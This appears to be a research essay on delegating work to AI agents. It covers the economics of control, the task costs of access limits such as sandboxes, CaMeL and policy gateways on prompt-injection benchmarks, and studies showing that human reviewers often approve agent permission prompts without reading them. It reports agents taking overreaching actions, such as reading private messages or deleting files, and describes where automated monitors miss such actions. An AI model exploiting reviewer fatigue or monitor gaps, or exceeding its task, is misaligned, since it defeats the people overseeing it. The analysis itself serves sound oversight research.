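Baker and Hubbard connected the two changes by comparing groups of similar hauls, such as long-distance food deliveries in refrigerated vans from California. Driver ownership fell most in the groups that adopted the most computers, and the relationship was strongest for long hauls, where drivers have the most room to speed and then rest. Baker and Hubbard estimate that the spread of computers was related to slightly more than a quarter of the overall fall. Trucks with computers also had better fuel economy, and the difference was greater for company drivers than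 for owners, as one would expect if monitoring changed how employees drove.

The evidence has weaknesses. Companies chose which trucks to equip, so something else may have encouraged both changes. The main estimates use only 426 of the 3,676 groups, because the method only works for groups that had both kinds of driver in both years. For short hauls the relationship was reversed, which Baker and Hubbard attribute to a bias in grouping the data.

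Still, better monitoring led these trucking companies to take some decisions back from drivers. Drivers still chose how to drive, though their driving was now recorded, but dispatchers gained the final say over where the truck went next. A firm with better logs of its AI agents might likewise let them do more of the work but give them less say over which work to do. It might also run an agent itself instead of buying a finished service from an outside supplier, because it could now check the quality of the agent's work.

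A companion study, *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard, 2003), used surveys from 1987, 1992 and 1997 to examine how the same computers affected whether companies shipped goods in their own trucks or hired a carrier. Features that recorded driving moved work towards companies' own fleets, where drivers often also unload and sort the cargo, because monitoring made it easier to trust a driver with this more complicated job. Features that reported a truck's location and carried messages moved work towards outside carriers, which could use them to find the next load.

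Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2009), in *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*, found a similar split among manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. Plant managers had more autonomy where firms used enterprise resource planning, software that gives them data on the whole business. Production workers had more autonomy where they used computer-aided design and manufacturing. Both groups had less autonomy where firms used data networks. People who can look up an answer can decide for themselves, while easier communication leads them to ask the boss instead. The results held when Bloom and colleagues used differences in telephone costs caused by national regulation, which makes it less likely that centralized firms had simply bought more networks.

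The same distinction should apply to tools for AI agents. A refund agent connected to the courier's records can settle more cases alone. An app that lets a manager approve a refund with one tap makes asking easier, so the firm may add approval gates. Vendors could sell both as better oversight, and a survey that combined them into one measure of "controls" might find no effect on delegation, even if the two had strong opposite effects.

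### Paying to stay in charge

So far, the manager has wanted control for what it brings. Experiments suggest that people also value it for itself.

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) had people play a delegation game in which one player could keep the right to choose a project or give it to the other. Players often kept that right even when giving it up would have earned them more money. Those in control also put more effort into finding a project than the payoffs justified, while many subordinates put in too little to maximize their own earnings.

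Some of those players may have been avoiding risk, or may have doubted that the other player would try. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), by Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz, describes an experiment designed to rule out these explanations. Each manager first stated the minimum effort they would require from a subordinate before delegating. At exactly that level, keeping control and delegating should have been equally attractive. Both options were gambles with known odds and payoffs, so the researchers later presented them to the manager as plain lotteries, with no decision attached, and asked what guaranteed sum each was worth.

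A person who cared only about money would have valued the two lotteries equally, but participants valued the one from delegating about 17% more on average. They had required terms that much better before they would let somebody else decide, so the 17% measures how much they valued being in charge.

When someone in a company keeps control because they enjoy it, the owners bear part of the cost. Dessein and Holden (2021) model hierarchies in which people get a private benefit from making decisions, and conclude that hoarding of decisions is worst at the top. This result is theoretical, but it is relevant to surveys of what executives want from AI agents. An executive who calls an approval rule prudent may be right or may just like approving things, and may not know which.

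This taste may not extend to software. Someone who hands a decision to another person also gives up status or power over that person, but an agent has no career to promote or block. The closest evidence is about forecasting algorithms. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey paid people to predict students' test scores accurately and let them use either their own forecasts or an imperfect statistical model's. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten points.

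People wanted some control over the model's forecasts but didn't insist on much. In a second study, they were almost as likely to choose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to two points as when they could adjust them by up to ten. People who could adjust the forecasts also did better, because they used the model more often and their changes couldn't make its forecasts much worse.

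If managers respond to agents in the same way, a limited right to intervene might persuade them to delegate a great deal. A retailer could let its staff overturn a few of the agent's refunds each week and stop requiring approval for the rest. That would take little work, and in Aghion and Tirole's terms the agent would have most of the real authority. But forecasting test scores involves low stakes and no irreversible actions, and the participants didn't have to answer to an employer for the results. A token adjustment could also reassure managers without making anyone safer.

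A firm could adapt Bartling, Fehr and Herz's method to measure how much its own managers value control. Suppose a retailer's clerks get 95% of refunds right, and a manager says an agent would have to get 98% right before it could settle refunds alone. The firm shows the manager two sets of results, one with 95% right and one with 98%, without revealing who or what produced them, and asks how much more the second is worth. A manager who says it is worth a good deal more has been requiring a substantial improvement in exchange for handing over the decision. If the agent gets 97% right, that requirement would leave the retailer with 20 fewer correct refunds in every 1,000.

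Some of the premium could be justified. Clerks tend to make scattered mistakes, whereas an agent that misreads a clause can repeat the mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices, and the firm may find the agent's mistake harder to explain to a customer. The firm could attribute the remaining difference to a preference for control only if the two sets of results showed the same pattern of errors, with the same consequences for the manager.

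## How access limits work and how much finished work they cost

The economic models assume a manager knows how much the organization loses by keeping control. Firms that limit AI agents mostly don't know, but computer scientists have begun to measure part of the loss by giving an agent the same tasks with and without a limit. In some of these tests the agent finishes almost as many tasks with the limit as without it, and in others fewer than half as many. Limits can also delay work and take up staff time, and someone has to set them up and maintain them.

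### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), when users often shared one computer. They held that every program and user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A program with few privileges does less damage when something goes wrong. If someone misuses a privilege, investigators also have fewer programs to check, so the rule helps with legibility as well as control. If a retailer lets only one of its 20 agents pay refunds, it only has to check that agent's log when a refund looks wrong.

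One of their examples shows how a limit can trade speed for oversight. An airline's reservation clerks can make and cancel bookings, while its boarding clerks can also print the list of passengers on a flight. The airline might keep the list from reservation clerks so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. The police may then wait longer, but the airline decides deliberately whether to release the list.

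Saltzer and Schroeder also thought that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it, because people then notice mistakes. If staff forget to give an agent a permission it needs, a task fails and someone complains. But if they list only the forbidden actions and forget one, everything appears to work and the gap may go unnoticed. Refusing access by default therefore helps staff find mistakes early, but a few tasks fail in the process.

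Least privilege is harder to apply to AI agents than to older software. A payroll program does the same thing every month, so staff can work out its permissions once. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that developers are therefore tempted to give it a broad set of tools and logins at the start. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), broad permissions help the agent finish its tasks but leave it with authority it doesn't need. The paper adds that starting with narrow permissions and asking users to approve each extension burdens them, and they are likely to approve large increases just to get on with the work.

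### The main mechanisms

| Limit | What it prevents | Who maintains it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Use of tools the task doesn't need | The agent's developers | Failed tasks when a tool is missing |
| Credentials that mirror the user's role | Access to records the user couldn't open | Staff who manage accounts | Set-up, and failed tasks when the role is out of date |
| Read-only access | Changes to records | The owner of each system | Staff time to make the changes |
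| Sandbox | Damage outside an isolated area | Engineers | Set-up and upkeep |
| Policy check before each call | Calls that break a written rule | Security staff, with people who know the work | Set-up, and failed tasks when a rule is too strict |
| Approval gate | Actions that a reviewer rejects | Managers, who choose what needs approval | Staff time and delay |
| Separation of untrusted text from decisions | Outside text choosing the agent's actions | Developers, who label each source of data | Failed tasks |

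The simplest access limit is a list of the tools an agent can use. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, offers at least 15 tools in every session, though summarizing a document takes only one. Developers have reason to remove the extra tools, because models often choose a more powerful tool than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 models did this in over 30% of cases.

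Credentials limit what each tool can reach. A refund agent with a refund clerk's login rights can open orders but not the payroll. This is fairly easy to set up, because the firm has usually already decided what its clerks may do. But a clerk's role covers many tasks, so an agent doing only one of them still has more access than it needs. *Authorization Architectures* recommends adding narrower limits. A system can check whether the current step needs the chosen tool, and whether the recipient and amount make sense. It can also restrict how much data a tool returns and how much authority a helper agent receives. The firm has to maintain each check it adds.

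Read-only access rules out wrong refunds altogether, but a clerk then has to make every payment.

A sandbox usually relies on the computer's operating system to confine the agent. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin teaching slides, explains that OpenAI's Codex blocks network access by default when it can write to a project folder, so software installations fail until the user allows access. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Sandboxes suit programming, where the agent produces files that a person can inspect before using them. A refund agent in a sandbox could practice making payments on a copy of the accounts, but it couldn't refund real customers.

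In Claude Code, individual users, project teams and organizations can all set access limits, and a ban at any level overrides permission at another. One instructor's slides advise students to start with stricter rules and relax them one at a time, once they can explain why each change is safe. The instructor runs an agent with very loose rules, relying instead on backups and a habit of reviewing changes.

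A policy check examines each call just before it runs. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a gateway between the agent and the firm's systems. The gateway checks whom the agent is working for, whether the task covers the action, and whether the action would complete a forbidden combination, such as reading private records and then sending a message outside the firm. It also scores each action by how irreversible, far-reaching and sensitive it is, and actions above a set score need a person's approval.

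The gateway also blocks any action it can't record, so the agent stops work when the log is unavailable, even if its next actions would all have been harmless. A firm that adopts this rule gives up some finished work to keep a complete record of what the agent does, though probably not much if its log is reliable.

The check takes about 0.05 milliseconds, so nearly all the burden of this design comes from writing the rules and losing the tasks they block. The designers sorted actions in a simulated office system with 32 tools into eight classes, then wrote rules forbidding seven pairs and eight longer sequences. They found that the number of rules depends on how many outcomes a firm wants to prevent, not on how many tools it has.

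Approval gates also predate AI. Saltzer and Schroeder used "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed.

The most elaborate designs keep outside text away from the agent's decisions. CaMeL, from 2025, divides the work between two models. Suppose a user asks it to pay the bill in a file. The first model writes a short program that opens the file, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment. This model sees the request but not the file, so text in the file can't add a step to the program. The second model reads the file and extracts the two values, but it has no tools. Software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the firm's policy before making the payment.

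### The same agent with and without limits

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, who designed CaMeL, reported encouraging early results in 2025. CaMeL finished 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system. AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office software. Researchers can also plant malicious instructions in the messages and files the agent reads. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) described CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's.

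Most later tests of such strict designs found larger losses. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with and without its policy checks. *SPA* (2026) tested a similar design that plans first and tracks where information goes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies for the same agent. One tracks where data came from, and the stricter one blocks consequential actions once the agent has untrusted text in view. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) took a lighter approach, using a system that learns which tools each kind of task needs.

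| Test on AgentDojo | Limit | Tasks finished without it | Tasks finished with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, banking only | CaMeL's policy checks | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| *SPA* | Checks on the flow of information | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement* | Policy on where data came from | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement* | Stricter information-flow policy | 83.7% | 33.2% |
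| *Bounded Agents* | Gateway, with no approvals available | 84% | 70% |
| *Bounded Agents* | Gateway, with simulated approvals | 84% | 76% |
| Sidik and Rokach | Learned tool list | 90.7% | 89.7% |

The rows are not directly comparable because they use different models and only the *Bounded Agents* runs included planted attacks. In most cases, the agents "without" the limit also had some restrictions. For example, CaMeL still had to plan before reading anything when its policy checks were off.

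In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested how planning first affects the share of tasks that agents finish. They gave teams of agents 112 tasks about industrial equipment, with and without CaMeL, and left CaMeL's policies off. CaMeL reduced the share of finished tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models.

Most of the failures came from having to commit to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes the need for another step becomes clear only after the first result. An ordinary agent adds the step, but CaMeL can follow only the paths in its original program. In other cases, a helper agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for different dates, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch.

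Strict policies also cause failures that a more capable agent couldn't avoid. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a bill or a letter and act on its contents, which is impossible if the policy forbids payments whose details came from an untrusted file. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a successor to CaMeL that finished 75% of the banking tasks with the same model. This system lets the planning model decide in advance which outside data to trust for a given purpose, which recovers some of these tasks but weakens the protection. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are around 20 points or more, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

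These losses would vary among a firm's agents. An agent that compiles a weekly sales report could probably follow a fixed plan with little trouble. A refund agent's job is to act on what customers write, so a strict separation would stop much of its work. Its developers could write the main branches in advance, such as paying the refund if the courier confirms the delay and otherwise asking a clerk, but unusual complaints would still go to the clerk.

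In the *Bounded Agents* test, approvals recovered less than half of the lost work. With no approvals available, the gateway lowered the agent's task completion rate by 13.9 percentage points. When the researchers simulated a person approving the actions that needed only approval, the loss was still 8.6 points. Other limits had blocked most of the lost tasks, and a reviewer could not override those limits.

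Less strict designs are also available. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared its own, looser design with an adapted version of CaMeL. CaMeL finished 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw and Progent, another system that checks policies before each call, each finished 59. Some of CaMeL's low score may come from how the researchers adapted it, since CaMeL's designers had reported 77% on the same benchmark. But SecureClaw let a few planted attacks through and CaMeL let through none, so a firm would still have to decide how much protection to give up for the extra 30 tasks.

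### Cheap limits and limits that help

Sidik and Rokach's learned tool list reduced the tools for summarizing from 15 to four, and the agent finished 87 AgentDojo tasks instead of 88. Checking each call added about a third of a second on average. In a separate run of 500 tasks, the system wrongly blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write files, which the researchers blame on unbalanced training data.

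The tool list also gave little protection on AgentDojo, where the share of successful attacks fell only from 90.3% to 88.9%. In the other run, it blocked every attempt to use the most dangerous tools. A tool list is therefore an easy way to remove powers that a task never needs, but it does much less to prevent misuse of the tools the task does need. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) takes the idea further by training the model to use no more authority than a task requires. That could reduce blocked calls, but a firm would then rely partly on the model's judgment.

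Limits can even increase how much work agents finish. In *Environment Steering* (2026), controls on where data could flow raised average task success on AgentDojo by 12.7%. One likely reason is that the controls keep malicious text from distracting the agent. The same controls were too strict for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that was already finishing nearly every task, and blocked some safe actions.

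It is unclear whether stronger models will lose less finished work to access limits. Peters-Gill and colleagues found an average loss of 13.4 points for the two strongest models they tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which implies an average loss of about 27 points for the other three. Strong models seem to write better plans, so they need to improvise less. If this continues, firms will give up less and less finished work for the protection.

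But stronger models can also lose more performance under access limits. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model has to prepare for every screen that might appear, so its plans averaged about 41 calls, compared with five in AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that never ran. Under these limits, leading models kept at most 57% of their performance, while some small open-source models improved by up to 19%. The small models probably benefited from following a careful plan, whereas the leading ones were already good at reacting to the screen.

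All these benchmarks count a blocked task as lost. In a firm, a clerk could often finish the task by hand, or an engineer could correct the rule that blocked it, so the firm would lose less finished work but more staff time. Most of the studies measure finished tasks and successful attacks but not the burden on users, which is one of several criteria that *Authorization Architectures* proposes.

### What the limit replaces

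Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from Microsoft, measured part of that burden in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. They argue that earlier studies overstate how much finished work is lost to access limits. Those studies compared a limited agent that got no help from people with an unlimited agent whose every action went ahead. In practice, many firms would make the unlimited agent ask before doing anything consequential, so its finished tasks would depend on approvals that the studies left out.

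The researchers therefore counted how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could finish without any approvals. With o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3% of the tasks. The same agent finished 35.5% when it tracked which data was trustworthy and asked only when an action broke the policy. The researchers' own design, which tells the agent about the policy so it can plan around it, finished 59.1%.

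The same access limit can reduce the work an agent finishes at one firm and increase it at another. It will block some tasks at a firm that previously let its agent act freely, but a firm that previously approved every action can let the agent do more alone, as supporters of better controls would expect. A survey that asked both firms whether they had "restricted" their agent would get the same answer from both.

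Kolluri and colleagues assume that a reviewer would approve every action in a task that ends well, and that staff have correctly labelled which data is trustworthy. They also point out that checking where an agent's data came from can replace human approvals only when those approvals are there for security. If a clerk approves refunds because the agent sometimes misreads the policy, this check won't catch the mistake.

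### The cost of waiting for approval

Approvals take up staff time and delay the job, and the delay is often much longer than the review itself. In a hypothetical job, 40 actions need approval. Each approval takes a reviewer 15 seconds, but each request waits six minutes before the reviewer gets to it.

| | Approvals | Staff time | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every such action | 40 | 10 minutes | 4 hours |
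| Use a sandbox and approve the rest | 6 | 90 seconds | 36 minutes |

The sandbox saves eight and a half minutes of staff time per job. If an engineer needs two working days to set it up, the firm has to run about 113 jobs to recover that time. The sandbox also shortens the delay by nearly three and a half hours per job, starting with the first, so a firm whose customers are waiting might build it even for a few dozen jobs.

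A quicker reviewer could have much the same effect. If someone answered each request within a minute, the 40 approvals would delay the job by at most 40 minutes. But the firm would need someone on call, and the reviewer would still spend ten minutes on every job.

Grouping decisions also reduces delay. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email containing ten tasks for an agent. The user could approve the ten actions separately or read the email once and confirm that the agent can trust it. At the rates above, the second option would cut the delay from an hour to six minutes. But the user would have to read the whole email carefully, because that one decision covers everything the agent does with the email.

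### Giving approvals to a second model

A firm can avoid most of the waiting by having another AI model approve actions. The check that replaced manual approval for many Claude Code users works in two stages. A fast filter first screens each risky action and blocks anything doubtful. The model then reviews each blocked action again more carefully and may allow it.

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and on the 52 real overreaching actions mentioned earlier.

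| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts wrongful blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also lets more overreaching actions through. If the agent also took ten overreaching actions in that time, a rate invented for illustration, the second stage would let through about one more of them. At that rate, Anthropic's choice is worthwhile if an overreaching action does less harm than about 780 wrongful blocks.

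A mistaken block does fairly little harm in Claude Code, because the agent usually finds another way to do the work. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops and asks the user. Fewer interruptions are probably worth the added risk for a programmer whose files have backups, but a bank whose agent can move money might prefer the fast filter's 850 interruptions.

In the invented job with 40 approvals, the second model would eliminate most of the ten minutes of staff time and four hours of waiting. If all 40 actions were harmless, the chance of at least one wrongful block would be about one in seven. The chance may be higher than that, since actions that need approval are likely to look riskier than average. The 17% rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

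These figures don't show whether the second model is worse than a person. Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts, but Anthropic did not measure how many of these 52 actions a tired reviewer would have caught.

### Delays that firms report

Firms rarely publish measurements like these for their own agents, so the evidence from companies comes mostly from surveys. Between April and June, IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 executives responsible for AI. IBM's *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (2026) reports that 75% of them said governance, risk or compliance "delays AI-driven action".

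This suggests that delay is common but doesn't show how much work organizations lose to it. An executive could agree with the statement whether their agents wait an hour once a month or their projects wait half a year. Some of the delays will have prevented expensive mistakes. And "governance, risk or compliance" covers far more than access limits, including legal reviews before an agent starts work.

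Some of the delay may add no oversight. In the same survey, 73% said they had defined where human oversight is non-negotiable, but only 61% said that decision rights over AI were clear and consistently applied. When nobody knows who can approve an action, the agent waits while people find out, and the firm learns nothing about what the agent is doing.

IBM also identified a "high-impact" group of executives, whose firms report that 63% of their AI projects deliver measurable results, compared with 43% for the rest. In this group, 96% said AI outputs can trigger actions autonomously, compared with 40% of the others. Executives in the group were also nearly four times as likely to say they could quickly pause or redirect their systems without disruption. This fits the view that good controls and delegation go together. But as with EY's survey, well-run firms may do better at both. The executives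 were also rating their own success, and IBM sells software for governing AI.

Another survey suggests that slow controls can reduce oversight, a cost that benchmarks can't capture. According to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026), the governance software company OneTrust found that a third of 1,200 business decision-makers had seen employees use unapproved AI because approved tools or processes weren't available soon enough. The firm then has no log of what its staff do with the unapproved tools. The survey's headline figure, that 96% had seen governance requirements slow or complicate at least one AI initiative in the past year, is less informative because even one extra form would count.

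### Does less supervision produce more?

Usage data might offer a more direct measure of how much work organizations give up for supervision. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from Jellyfish, a company that tracks the productivity of software teams, combined records from Claude Code with records of the code that developers submitted. Long turns in which the person was active for at most 30% of the time added a net total of about 11,800 lines of code each, compared with about 1,000 for long turns in which the person was active for more than half the time.

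Jellyfish's data don't establish that supervision cuts an agent's output by nine tenths. People may step in because the agent is already struggling. They may also supervise some kinds of work more closely, such as repairing a delicate part of a program, where a good result might be ten changed lines. Jellyfish acknowledges that it can't tell these explanations apart. Its data also don't show whether a person interrupted the agent or gave it more information.

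Jellyfish's measure of supervision exaggerates the pattern. It is the share of a turn during which the person is active, so the same amount of attention counts as less supervision in a longer turn. Two minutes of typing is half of a four-minute turn but about 2% of a 90-minute one. A longer turn also gives the agent more time to write code.

Lines of code are a poor measure of finished work. An agent can add thousands of lines by copying a library or generating test data, while a programmer who replaces 500 clumsy lines with 50 good ones lowers the count by 450.

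Commits (saved sets of changes) and merged pull requests are somewhat better measures, and both rise with the length of a turn. But longer turns give the agent more time to produce work, so output per hour is a fairer comparison. Jellyfish doesn't publish the average length of each group's turns. Its median session lasts one minute, and the longest 0.1% last roughly 90 minutes or more, so the calculation below assumes two minutes for the shorter turns and 90 for the longest.

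| | Shortest 90% of turns | Longest 0.1% of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per turn | 0.020 | 0.404 |
| Merged pull requests per turn | 0.016 | 0.178 |
| Assumed length | 2 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Commits per hour | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Merged pull requests per hour | 0.48 | 0.12 |

On these assumptions, the longest turns produce 20 times as many commits per turn but fewer than half as many per hour. The hourly rates would be equal only if the shorter turns averaged about four and a half minutes, which seems unlikely when the median session is one minute. The longest turns produce fewer commits per hour partly because agents on long turns are often waiting. Jellyfish found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests and other checks to finish.

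A firm may care more about its employees' hours than the agent's. If a programmer spends one minute on a short turn and five on a 90-minute one, the long turn produces about four times as many commits per minute of the programmer's attention. That would be a gain from leaving the agent alone, provided the code is good, but checking the code takes attention too. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, a careful reader would need almost 24 hours to read the 11,800 lines that a long, lightly supervised turn adds on average.

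## Whether limited agents are in fact overseen

Making an AI agent wait for approval slows it down whether or not the reviewer reads the request. If the reviewer clicks "allow" without looking, the firm gets no oversight in return for the delay. Several studies from 2026 suggest that this happens often, although the best-known figure is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What a high approval rate means

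By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from its earlier figure of 93%. The company sees such a high rate as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show whether a reviewer is overseeing an agent, because most requests are probably harmless. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only that one approves 99%. A reviewer who catches half of the dangerous requests approves 99.5%, and one who never reads any requests approves 100%. A firm could hardly use approval rates to tell these three reviewers apart.

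Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than individual commands, which is plausible because plans are easier to read. But users can also reject a safe plan because they want something else built.

A better test is to insert requests that a reviewer ought to refuse, then count how many the reviewer catches.

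### Tests with known bad requests

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands at permission prompts. It had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the real command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

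The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence for approval fatigue, though fast clickers may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers had none of their own files at stake, so developers working on their own projects would probably do better. Even if those developers caught four times as many, they would still miss almost half. Anthropic published the results while announcing that the automated check would replace manual approval as the default, so it had an interest in the comparison.

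The earlier estimate that 29 in every 100 dangerous actions went ahead before that replacement assumed that human reviewers missed only 5%. If they miss 86%, as the testers did, the number is about 90. The automated check would then be a large improvement for most users, though not necessarily for the few who read every request.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Some of the gap may be due to differences in the work being done, because Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes.

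Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions involving email, travel and errands. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the overreaching ones. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since 30 of the 34 allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that call the figure falls to 32%, but about a third of the participants let the assistant read private messages, and as many let it permanently delete an old work file.

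These participants did much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan described every action in plain language and asked for only 18 decisions, whereas the testers had to read technical commands while doing other work. Either difference could matter, but neither study tested which one did.

Reducing the number of prompts was not enough to improve the decisions. Yan had another 35 participants write standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They saw about 11 prompts each and approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Cautious participants who chose "never" for a kind of action didn't see prompts about it, which would raise the approval rate among those who did. But the group also blocked a smaller share of all overreaching actions, about 40% compared with 60% for people who were asked about each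 action individually. The comparison is not fully randomized, because Yan later recruited extra participants for the group with standing rules alone. Participants reported a high sense of control in every group, including the one that blocked the least.

### What reviewers say about their attention

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they make permission decisions. They interviewed 18 between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permission requests.

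Only 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, so at least 24 of the 75 who said they paid close attention did not say they read carefully. A third said they skimmed, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Some may have been saving their attention for risky requests, since 76.6% said they looked harder when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But a third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher.

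The interviews suggest that practitioners oversee agents less closely because of habit, time pressure and trust. A practitioner who had worried about permissions at first "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests. A practitioner with three hours to deliver something described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it if it worked. Some interviewees paid less attention after the agent had performed reliably several times.

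Relaxing oversight after a run of good work can be a reasonable response to evidence, as in the earlier example of a firm learning from clean deployments, but a deadline gives no evidence that the agent has become safer. Approvals given for either reason look the same in the log.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 67% did, a difference that chance could explain. Code review alone can miss harmful actions, because an agent can read a password file or delete a database without leaving any sign in the finished code.

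Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to review actions less closely before approving them, and showed no sign of using more safeguards to compensate. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Skipping close review can be sensible for a routine web search, but 21% often skipped it when an agent tried to read secrets or other sensitive files.

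| What people said or did | Share |
|---|---|
| Said they paid close attention to permission requests (Salerno and colleagues) | 70% |
| Said they read requests carefully (Salerno and colleagues) | 48% |
| Said they often approved at least one type of action without close review (Wu and colleagues) | 64% |
| Overreaching actions refused when people approved every action (Yan) | 60% |
| Dangerous commands refused in a coding test (Anthropic) | 14% |

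The samples and tasks differ too much for the table to show how far people overstate their attention. To measure that, researchers would have to survey reviewers and then plant bad requests in the same reviewers' work.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied records of 11,429 real reviews of agents' code by 400 people over seven months in 2025. The approval rate rose gradually from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

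Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. However, better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation.

### What managers report

The market research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million, Pogorelec reported in November 2026. Depending on the type of AI, between 54% and 59% said their teams' systems could act within defined rules without routine review, or could finish whole processes without human approval.

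Pogorelec doesn't name the survey's sponsor or quote its questions, although the only executive named is the head of Avanade, an IT consultancy. The figures also combine agents that work within tight rules, which may need no routine review, with agents that finish an entire process alone, which may need a lot. The survey covered five types of AI, including predictive analytics and robotic process automation (software that repeats set steps). It therefore doesn't establish that most AI agents work unsupervised.

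In the same survey, 45% believed their people used AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability, and 37% said AI had confused who owned a decision. If nobody knows who is responsible for a decision, people are unlikely to feel obliged to check the record of it.

### People who monitor machines

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge anticipated much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and other automated systems. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are poorly suited to this job. Vigilance experiments had found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could no longer watch effectively for rare events. Operators who seldom do the work themselves also lose the skills they need in an emergency.

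Bainbridge argued that when a computer decides faster or uses more information than a person can, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the outcome seems acceptable. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they mean.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people perform several flight tasks while an automated system monitored the engines. People caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability alternated between high and low. People with no other tasks caught nearly all of them. Oversight is therefore close to its weakest when a busy employee supervises a consistently good agent.

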